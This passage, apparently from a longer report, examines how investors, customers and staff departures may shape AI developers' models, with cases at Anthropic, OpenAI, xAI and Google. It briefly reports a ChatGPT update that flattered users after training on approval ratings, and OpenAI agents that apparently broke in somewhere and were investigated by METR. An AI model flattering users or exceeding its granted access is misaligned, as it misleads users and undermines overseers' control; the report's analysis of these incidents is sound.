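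The best evidence that the need for money changed a commitment at Anthropic comes from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In March 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer of FTX's stake in the company, citing national security. *Leaked Memo* (Wired, 2025) quotes a July 2025 message in which Amodei told staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He thought the Middle East might have $100 billion or more to invest, and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without that money. He accepted that the investment would probably enrich dictators, but wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

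Amodei also explained how an investor might gain influence without a vote. The company has a reason not to upset a fund that might join its next round, which gives the fund some "soft power". He proposed accepting purely financial investments and refusing anything else the investors asked for. Qatar's sovereign fund took part in Anthropic's next round, in September 2025, and Abu Dhabi's MGX joined one in February 2026.

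The memo is unusually good evidence because it contains a reason for the change, while an observer normally has only the dates. It is also evidence of direction, since Amodei made the decision himself. But it concerns who may own shares, and a company can change that without changing how its model answers. To look for an effect on Claude, someone could ask versions from before and after September 2025 about the treatment of migrant workers in Qatar, then ask the same questions about a neighbouring state that hadn't invested. If only the answers about Qatar became milder, the investment would be a plausible cause.

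### What Anthropic's investors can vote on

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a Form S-1, the registration a company needs before it can sell shares to the American public. Anthropic went public less than four weeks later. AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put the company's value at $1.5 trillion. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same time. Five of the seven already sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity.

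Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Main holders | Financial stake | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote, shared among all holders |
| F | A company formed by the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects most of the board |
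| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | Yes | None, unless the law requires one |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Certain limited matters |

The main outside holders have a great deal of money in Anthropic but almost no votes. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6% of the stock and Google 13.4%, all of it Class N. Anthropic also warns buyers of Class A shares that they generally can't affect the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

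The founders are in the opposite position. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly 13% of the outstanding stock. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with less than 3%, but they would keep 50.1% of the general vote. But if most of them can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes follow those of the Class A holders. The share disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

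Outside investors had slightly more formal power before the listing. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong contributor loops (2026), holders of voting preferred shares, the kind that venture investors usually buy, then elected one of the seven directors. The general vote now fills three seats, and the founders can win all three. We would not expect this if investors gained control as they put in more money. Anthropic may have been able to insist on founder control because so many people wanted its shares.

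### Who controls the trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects the other four directors. Anthropic created the trust in 2023, when it closed its third major funding round, to help the board balance profit against the company's public mission. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic. They serve renewable one-year terms and appoint their own successors, so the trust also filters who oversees the company.

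The mix of trustees has changed quickly. The four trustees in October 2025 were Neil Buddy Shah, Kanika Bahl, Zach Robinson and Richard Fontaine, according to Wikiwand, a copy of Wikipedia. Robinson ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Bahl ran a global health charity. A year later both had left. The new trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who also advises the US government on national security. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. If he is right, the trustees may be better at noticing a conflict of interest than at judging whether a model is dangerous.

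The trust also has only indirect influence on the model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that, according to Anthropic's filing, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees choose directors, directors supervise executives, and executives and staff decide how to train Claude. A new trustee's opinions on abortion, say, would have to pass through all these people to affect Claude's answers.

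Other people can overrule the trust in some circumstances. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's original designers for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a safeguard that lets a supermajority of stockholders override the trust, with the required majority growing over time. The charter in force in early October 2026 contained no such override, and loops inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them. Employees' Class E shares carry votes only on specified protections, not on ordinary business.

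Requiring employees' votes for an override links the funding filter to the hiring filter. If Anthropic's culture interview works, the staff should be a check on founders who want to weaken the trust for profit, but many of the voters will be people whose wealth depends on the share price if coached candidates have made the interview useless.

### What votes leave out

OpenAI's boardroom crisis shows that funders can influence a company even when they have no vote on its board. In November 2023 the board, which controlled the company, fired chief executive Sam Altman. He returned four days later after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on that board. An outside review found that a breakdown in trust, rather than a dispute about AI safety, had led to the firing, so the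 episode is weak evidence about investors' values.

Amazon and Google have several possible sources of influence over Anthropic besides their shares. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and about $121.3 billion with Google by 2033, whether or not it uses the computing. Both also resell Claude and make rival models. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the resulting conflicts of interest "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". Zinner points out, though, that having contractual rights isn't evidence that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

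Investors have also agreed to invest in a company that may not maximise their returns. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This legal duty leaves directors a lot of discretion and doesn't specify when they should delay a model.

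How a company describes itself to investors may be better evidence of what it thinks they want. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the company's willingness to bear costs for safety. On his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI, and it won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Lawyers shape every prospectus, so its tone is a poor guide to what staff believe. Comparing it with the company's published constitution would be more useful. If Anthropic later toned down the constitution's passages on catastrophic risk to match the prospectus, concern for investors would have influenced a document used to train the model.

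### Promises that stand in the way of money

OpenAI provides stronger evidence that investors can make a developer change a commitment. From 2019, it capped the returns its investors could earn, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent. In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to a deal of up to $40 billion, but disclosed that the total could fall to $20 billion unless OpenAI restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed its restructuring in October and dropped the caps. Because SoftBank had disclosed in advance that the funding depended on the restructuring, readers don't have to infer the connection from the dates alone.

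Investors didn't get everything they might have wanted. Earlier proposals would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants, but after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. It owns 26% of the business and can appoint and remove every director. Its Safety and Security Committee can stop a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

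On paper, these powers are broader than those of Anthropic's trust, which chooses four of seven directors. But the Foundation gains when OpenAI's value rises, whereas Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Two partial exceptions are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and sits only on the Foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026 and can attend the company's board meetings but can't vote. Christiano was also one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, so the two bodies have drawn on the same small circle of safety researchers.

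Under OpenAI's rules, the chief executive or someone he designates first decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The committee can stop a release only if its members are willing to contradict that decision. One critic interviewed by Fortune expects that if the structure hurts OpenAI's attempt to go public, the company may ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement. Observers can check this prediction by saving the agreement now and comparing it with the version in force after a listing.

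xAI, which makes Grok, has fewer barriers between its owner and its model. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up its status as a public benefit corporation by May 2024, the same month it announced a $6 billion funding round. It later took money from sovereign funds in Qatar and Abu Dhabi. SpaceX bought the company in February 2026, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. Where one person has this much control, a change in the model's answers is at least as likely to come from an instruction as from a funding filter.

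Timing alone is weak evidence that money influenced a policy change, even when it looks suspicious, as it does with xAI. In February 2026, less than two weeks after announcing a $30 billion funding round, Anthropic removed a pledge to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping alone wouldn't help while competitors carried on. If a developer announces a large deal every 90 days, and an observer is suspicious of any policy change within 30 days before or after one, those periods cover 60 of every 90 days. Two-thirds of all policy changes would then look suspicious even if money had nothing to do with them. Written conditions like SoftBank's, or a stated reason like Amodei's, are much more informative.

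### What customers pay for

Customers are better placed than investors to influence a model because they use it. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023, and the buyers there are mostly businesses. A bank that wants help with software has no interest in Claude's views on immigration, but it may well prefer a model that never embarrasses it in front of a customer. If enough buyers share that preference, the company has a reason to train Claude to be cautious on contested subjects, even if nobody involved holds a particular view on them.

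The same pressure can work through product tests on individual users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released it after small-scale trials suggested that users liked it. In Sober's terms, OpenAI had selected for approval, which led to an unintended selection of flattery.

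Advertising could strengthen this filter. OpenAI began showing advertisements in the free version of ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, and one of its researchers resigned over the decision. Anthropic has said Claude will remain ad-free. Subscribers pay the same however long they talk to a chatbot, and long conversations cost the company money. With advertising, longer or more frequent conversations can also bring in revenue. A team that compares versions of a model by how often people come back may then keep the more agreeable or more gripping version each time.

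OpenAI said that advertisements wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers and wouldn't appear near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Both promises are about individual answers, so a company could keep them and still choose the model that best holds people's attention. Excluding politics may weaken advertising's effect on political conversations, since they earn no advertising revenue directly.

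A tester could look for a direct effect by putting the same questions to ChatGPT with and without advertisements, making sure that the same model answers both, and checking whether the version with advertisements recommends more purchases. This wouldn't detect the slower effect of advertising on which model OpenAI chooses to release, because OpenAI may give that model to paying users too. To detect the slower effect, a tester would have to track OpenAI's successive models and compare them with those of a developer that doesn't sell advertising.

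### The Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tests the idea that paying customers shape a model's values, because a customer demanded a change and the developer refused. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government rejected these restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk in early 2026.

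The courts have since disagreed, partly because the government used two different laws. On August 27, a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other, two to one. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case in October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

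Anthropic refused the government's terms, so the simplest version of the theory, that developers give customers whatever they want, is wrong. But the Pentagon was a minor customer. Its contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, while the company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The designation was a bigger threat than losing the contract because it could drive away other businesses that work with the military. Anthropic's finance chief told a court in March that this might cost the company billions of dollars. Even so, Anthropic completed the largest stock offering in history. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) put "Trump risk" in the headline of their report on the prospectus, and investors bought the shares anyway. A demand from Amazon or Google would be a harder test, because they supply Anthropic's computing as well as a large part of its sales.

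The dispute also shows how a customer can act as a filter without changing any model. Within hours of the breakdown in talks, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. If the military buys only from developers that accept its terms, the mix of models it uses will change through selection alone, even if every developer trains the same model as before. Someone who looked only at Claude would miss this large effect on the models in military use.

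The appeals court's reasoning could extend this filter. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. If government buyers applied that argument more widely, they would favour developers that give up control of a model after selling it, whatever values those developers trained into it. This would most affect smaller developers that depend on government contracts.

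### Linking funders to answers

No well-known study has tested whether a change in who funds a developer changes how its models answer. AI has nothing comparable to Gentzkow and Shapiro's study of newspaper owners or Martin and McCrain's study of Sinclair. The ownership record can show who can remove directors, who would profit from a decision and when each investor arrived. It can also rule out some suspicions, since a fund can't have influenced a model that finished training before the fund was involved. It can't show what an investor asked for in private, or whether anyone changed the training as a result.

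There are too few developers to fill the gap by comparing them with one another. Suppose six companies make leading models, and three have taken money from Gulf states. There are 20 ways to pick three companies out of six, so even if funding has no effect, there is a 1 in 20 chance that the three with Gulf money will have the three models most favourable to Gulf governments. The strongest possible result would therefore only just reach the usual standard of statistical significance. In practice the comparison is harder still, because MGX has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, which leaves few leading American developers without Gulf money to compare them with.

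Tracking changes within each company would be more promising. Each month, researchers could ask every major model a fixed set of questions and save the answers. Some questions would be about the developer's large investors and customers, and others about similar organisations with no connection to it. When a new investor arrived, researchers could check whether the model's answers about that investor shifted more than its answers about other organisations, and whether rivals' models shifted too. They would have to start before the deal, because old models can't be questioned once developers withdraw them.

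## Checking the departure filter

When OpenAI put advertisements into ChatGPT, one researcher resigned in protest and most of her colleagues stayed. If this happens often enough, each contested decision changes who is left to argue about the next one, even if nobody at the company wants its critics gone. To check for this filter, outsiders would have to compare the views of people who left with the views of people who stayed. But only a few people resign publicly, and outsiders learn very little about what anyone else thinks.

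### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman described the choices of an unhappy member of an organisation in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). She can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change things from inside, which he called voice. Loyalty is the attachment that makes her slower to leave and more willing to try voice first. Managers learn from complaints what has gone wrong, but from an unexplained resignation they learn only that something has.

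One of Hirschman's examples is a state school where the teaching gets worse. The parents who care most about teaching move their children to private schools, if they can afford to. These parents could also have told the school exactly where it was failing, so it loses its best critics and comes under less pressure to improve. Hirschman thought people generally complain less when they can easily leave.

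Leading AI researchers can easily leave their employer, because other companies compete to hire them. Suppose a few researchers think their employer tests its models too hastily, and they move to a competitor. The next proposal to shorten testing then meets less opposition, which may give colleagues who share their concern a reason to leave too.

But exit doesn't always weaken voice. In East Germany in 1989, as Hirschman later acknowledged, the growing number of people leaving helped prompt protests by people who wanted to stay. Loyalty can also discourage voice in a job, because managers may treat a complaint as disloyal. A loyal employee may then neither leave nor speak, so employees can seem to agree more than they do.

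### How fast departures change a staff

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees. Half of them hold some view, and so do half of its recruits each year. Every year, 20% of the employees who hold the view leave, compared with 10% of those who don't. In the first year, the company loses 100 employees who hold the view and 50 who don't. If headcount stays constant, it hires 150 replacements, 75 of whom hold the view, and ends the year with 475 employees who hold it and 525 who don't.

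The holders' share keeps falling until both groups lose the same number of people each year. This happens at one third, when the 333 holders and the 667 others each lose about 67 people a year. The decline is slow, and the share is still 41% after five years and 37% after ten.

Now suppose that headcount doubles every year. After the same 150 departures, the company needs 1,150 recruits, and half of them hold the view. Holders end the first year with 975 of the 2,000 jobs, or 49%, and their share eventually settles at 48%. Once the shares have settled, they follow a simple formula:

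odds among staff = odds among recruits × (g + d₂) / (g + d₁)

Here g is the yearly growth in headcount, d₁ is the share of holders who leave each year, and d₂ is the share of non-holders who do. With no growth, the exit rates given above cut the odds in half. When headcount doubles each year (g = 1), the odds fall by only about 8%.

The formula assumes that the mix of recruits stays the same. If potential applicants hear why the dissenters left and decide not to apply, the odds among recruits fall too, and fast growth then speeds up the change instead of slowing it.

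The effect of departures also depends on which group is growing. A company may double in size while the group that writes its model's rules stays at ten people. For that group g is zero, and departures can change its mix of views much more than they change the company's.

### Anthropic's founders and Google's ethics team

The departures with the largest known consequences are also among the earliest. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020, and several colleagues left around the same time to found Anthropic with him. They argued that their approach to safety was more responsible than OpenAI's, according to KSL's *'Gambling with our lives'*. In a friendly announcement, OpenAI thanked Amodei and said it expected the new project to focus more on research than on products.

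Years later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a blunter explanation of why so many safety researchers had left. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, he told the New Yorker that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work. This is close to Schneider's theory, which predicts that people who don't fit an organisation's leadership tend to leave.

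At Google, the departures followed a dispute about a research paper. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's Ethical AI team, had written with several colleagues about the risks of large language models, including the biases they pick up from training text. In November 2020, Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for complying and said she would otherwise arrange a date to leave. In early December, Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, but Gebru says it fired her. Jeff Dean, who then ran Google's AI research, said the paper had ignored too much relevant work.

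Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, in February 2021. It said she had moved confidential documents out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru.

### OpenAI in 2024

Between November 2023 and mid-2024, OpenAI lost at least seven people who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for systems that could do most economically valuable work. The count in The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*, which draws on reporting by Vox, includes Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI dismissed over alleged leaks.

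The best known of the others were Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team's work on controlling AI far more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, had resigned in April because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached AGI.

According to *OpenAI exodus*, a blog post on the resignations, Kokotajlo gave up equity that made up 85% of his family's net worth to avoid signing a non-disparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising OpenAI. In its exit papers, OpenAI threatened to take back equity that departing employees had already earned if they refused to sign. After Vox made this public in May 2024, Altman said that he hadn't known about the threat and was embarrassed by it, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned equity.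 The company then released most former employees from the agreements. *OpenAI mojo*, a critical commentary, argues that this didn't fully restore employees' confidence, because as of July 2025 OpenAI could still stop former staff from selling their shares.

These terms affected what former employees said publicly as well as who stayed. One former employee in *OpenAI exodus* answered "no comment" when asked why he had quit, so he may have had a serious objection or none. The terms may also have kept some critics at the company, since leaving to speak freely would have cost them a fortune. Financial penalties for leaving can therefore weaken the departure filter while hiding how much dissent there is.

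In August 2024, Kokotajlo estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI remained (Goldman 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). That is a large loss, about 47%, but the figure is one critic's estimate, made after he had left the company. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about risks was crucial.

Kokotajlo suspected that most of the others had left because they shared his fears, but he couldn't speak for all of them. One of those who left was co-founder John Schulman, who said he wanted to concentrate on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) and return to hands-on research. He said OpenAI's leaders had supported alignment research. Schulman moved to Anthropic, and about six months later to Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati.

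Kokotajlo also warned of groupthink among those who remained. He thought the majority's opinion and the staff's incentives determined which views seemed reasonable at a company. If he is right, a dissenter's departure can also change the views of those who stay, because the remaining dissenters are in a smaller minority and some may adopt the majority's view.

### February 2026

Several people left leading AI developers within about a week of each other in February 2026. They gave quite different reasons, though newspapers often treated the departures as one story.

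Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, published a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but CNN noted that he mentioned Anthropic only vaguely and didn't say why he was leaving. Anthropic thanked him for his research and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. He planned to study poetry, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*.

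Zoë Hitzig, the researcher who left OpenAI over advertising, wrote in a New York Times essay that people had told ChatGPT about their illnesses and religious beliefs because they thought it had no ulterior motive. She expected OpenAI's need for revenue to gradually weaken its promise to keep advertisements from influencing ChatGPT's answers.

The Wall Street Journal reported in the same week that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in January. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce pornographic content, and had raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male employee and that the decision had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false". Outsiders don't know which account is true, so they can't tell whether this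 was a case of filtering.

OpenAI also disbanded its seven-person mission alignment team, whose job was to keep AGI development true to the company's purpose of benefiting humanity. Joshua Achiam, who led the team, said its research was wrapping up and took the title of chief futurist. A team can close without its members leaving or its work stopping. In July 2026, OpenAI split up its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and gave responsibility for subjects such as biological and cyber risks to senior staff in other teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*. An observer should find out where the people and their tasks went before counting a closed team as a loss.

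### Coxon and the colleagues who agreed with him

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He also argued that private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

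Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after only four months, two months before he would have received any of its equity. This makes it less likely that he was trying to raise the value of his own shares, although he still held equity in OpenAI. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that the pressure to race would eventually make it cut corners. Anthropic replied that it had always been open about the risks and had built some of the industry's strongest safeguards.

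Two senior colleagues then agreed with much of what he had written. Evan Hubinger, who led Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who led its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

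These statements count strongly against the idea that Anthropic's worried staff leave and its unworried staff remain. If that were happening, we would expect the longest-serving employees to be the least worried, but Marks described more worry among senior staff. His remark is an impression rather than a survey, and it doesn't rule out a weaker filter. Anthropic recruited most of its early staff from the AI safety community, and those who stayed would tend to be senior by now, so senior staff could be more worried even if some of their worried colleagues had left.

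Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all thought that AI might kill everyone, but Coxon concluded that he should stop building it, while the other two kept working at Anthropic. Departures may therefore filter a developer's staff heavily by whether they think it is acceptable to work there, and hardly at all by how dangerous they think the technology is. This filter could affect how a model discusses a halt to AI development, but it gives no reason to expect the model to favor one side on taxes or abortion.

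Staff have also spoken out in larger numbers. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading developers signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. That number is equivalent to about 6% of the 20,900 researchers and engineers in the largest recent study of AI staff, although some signers may not have been researchers or engineers.

Whether people keep speaking up depends partly on what happens to those who do. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an independent evaluator it had brought in to investigate a break-in by its own AI agents. He said talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking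 out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers feared that the way OpenAI had communicated the firings would discourage open disagreement. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because colleagues have to guess which behaviour led to the firings.

A few days earlier, David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, announced that he had left after three and a half years. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, because he thought it left too little room for care between launches. OpenAI said it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

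### Counting everyone who leaves

A list of resignations can't show how unusual they are, because it leaves out the people who stayed and the people who left without saying so publicly. Zeki Data, a British firm, provides a better count. It used public information to track the 20,900 people mentioned above, who work in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the main results. The last column below applies the formula for settled shares to Zeki's growth figures and the same invented exit rates of 20% and 10%.

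| Developer | Arrivals per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff | Where a view held by half of recruits would settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% | 44.0% |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% | 47.8% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% | 48.5% |

Even if dissenters left twice as often as everyone else, growth at OpenAI and Anthropic would hide most of the effect. DeepMind would be affected more. Its ratio was about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023, so its growth has probably slowed. The true figure in the last column would then be lower.

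The ratios also give a rough estimate of how many people leave. If Anthropic grew at its average rate in 2025, 22 arrivals per departure means that about 7 people left for every 100 there at the start of the year. If half of the original staff and half of the recruits held some view, and all 7 who left held it, the view's share would fall only from 50% to just under 49%. So for Anthropic as a whole, the choice of recruits matters far more than departures.

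The same calculation for OpenAI gives about 21 departures per 100. Kokotajlo's estimate for its safety staff, 47 per 100 in well under a year, is more than double that. The comparison is crude because it covers different years and jobs, but it suggests safety staff left unusually fast in 2024. Departures from a group of 30 would barely change the company's overall figures.

Zeki's data count exits accurately enough to be useful, but they exclude managers, executives and non-technical staff, some of whom write or approve a model's rules. They may also miss people who don't update their public profiles, which those who leave AI have little reason to do. Most importantly, they don't record anyone's values, and as Hirschman observed, an exit alone doesn't show why the person left.

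### Why public resignations mislead

People who leave over a principle have a reason to announce it, and journalists have a reason to report it. Suppose 1,000 people leave AI companies in a year, 20 of them over safety. If 10 of those 20 explain publicly why they left, and 5 of the other 980 do, two-thirds of the public explanations will be about safety, even though safety concerns caused only 2% of the departures.

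Some people who leave over safety will give a bland reason or none because they fear losing money or future jobs, which produces an error in the other direction. Nobody knows which error is larger, so an observer shouldn't treat the public cases as typical or assume that everyone who left quietly was content.

Pay explains many moves. In January 2026, three members of Thinking Machines' founding team returned to OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher in touch with the start-up's staff, who said that the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". The researcher also mentioned frustration over the start-up's unclear product plans. The smaller companies may also have struggled to get enough computing power for research.

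Barret Zoph, one of the three, shows how hard it can be to classify even a single departure. Thinking Machines reportedly told its staff that it had fired him for unethical conduct. OpenAI said that he had already told Murati he was thinking of leaving, and that it didn't share the concerns about him. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* noted that by June he was leaving OpenAI again, without a public explanation.

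Values and ambition can also be hard to separate. Several current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that their colleagues were leaving for better pay, but also because of low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. DeepMind was focusing more on its Gemini products and had made some research harder to publish. One former engineer said people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab. If those people leave and product engineers replace them, DeepMind's staff will care less about open science. That would be a change in values, but it has no obvious connection to how Gemini answers a moral question.

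Developers could avoid most of these problems by surveying all their staff every year and later comparing the answers of those who left with those of staff who stayed. Those who left would have answered before resigning, so they could not adjust their answers afterwards to justify leaving. An outside body would have to hold the names, or employees thinking of quitting might not answer honestly.

### When leavers join a rival

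Of the people who left DeepMind in the 12 months before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. At least 60% therefore went to another company that builds leading AI models, and few of them can have left because they thought nobody should build such models. They may still have thought that one company would do it better than another. According to Axios, top researchers consider, among other things, whether a company's leaders will use their power responsibly and in line with the researchers' own beliefs.

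Such moves sort people between developers without changing the industry's overall mix. For example, two companies might have 100 employees each, half of whom put caution ahead of speed. If 10 cautious employees move from the first company to the second, and 10 who are not in the cautious half move from the second to the first, the first company becomes 40% cautious and the second 60%, but the share across both is still 50%.

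The effect would depend on which company's model people use. Someone who uses only the second company's model might benefit from the first company's loss. But if the first company's model has many more users, the same exchange could make the typical user's model less cautious. When people leave the industry altogether, as Coxon said he would, no other developer gains what their employer lost.

Sorting should also make rival models less alike, so comparing them could reveal it, though comparison wouldn't reveal a lean that all developers share. A difference between two models wouldn't prove sorting, since the companies also use different data and write different rules.

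### From a departure to a model's answers

To link a departure to a change in a model, an observer needs to know what the person controlled, such as a passage of the constitution, the instructions for raters or the choice of training text. A dated record should then show that this material changed after the person left, and that the company hadn't already decided to change it. Finally, models trained on the new material should answer differently only on the subjects it covers.

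The order of events matters because people often resign over a decision the company has already made. OpenAI had decided to sell advertising before Hitzig left, so her departure can't have caused that decision. The same applies to the plan for an adult mode that Beiermeister opposed. Their absence could make later decisions easier, so an observer would have to examine those.

Departures unrelated to values would make a better test. If the person who drafted a model's rules on politics leaves because a rival company triples her pay, she isn't reacting to a change in policy. If the rules and the model's answers then drift away from her views, her departure is a plausible cause. Economists have used a similar method to measure how much leading scientists contribute, by studying their collaborators' work after the scientists died suddenly.

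None of the departures from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic meets this standard for the company the person left. Gebru studied bias in training text, which is close to the source of a model's values, but Google didn't release a public chatbot until 2023, so outsiders have no earlier version to compare. Coxon worked on pretraining for four months, alongside many others. Leike's team mainly studied how to control future systems. Goldman points out that AGI safety researchers also developed some of the most effective ways to control today's models, so losing them could plausibly have affected ChatGPT. Nobody has published a comparison that isolates this effect.

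The evidence is better for the companies that people joined. Leike, Schulman, Jeffrey Wu and Amanda Askell all worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI and have since left. Askell had already moved to Anthropic when the InstructGPT paper appeared in 2022, and Leike and Schulman followed in 2024. At Anthropic, Askell wrote most of Claude's constitution, so her move from OpenAI to work on Claude's values is well documented. But no one knows how different the constitution would be if someone else had drafted it, or how OpenAI's Model Spec would read if she had stayed.

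## Testing whether a filter reached the model

Researchers can retrain a small model with different text or different raters, though they can't go back and have a different philosopher draft Claude's constitution. Such experiments are the best way to find out whether a model leans a certain way because the people who shaped it differ from the public. Researchers first need to establish that the model leans at all.

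### Measuring the lean

The obvious method is to give the model a political questionnaire and make it pick an answer to every question, but even clear results may not match how the model votes on specific policies. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) mentions one audit in which 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular online test, and another in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

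Forced choices mislead partly because the format affects the answer. Models tend to favour options in certain positions, and a small change of wording can change what they pick. A model that has no settled view but tends to agree with any statement will look left-wing if most of the statements on the questionnaire are left-wing.

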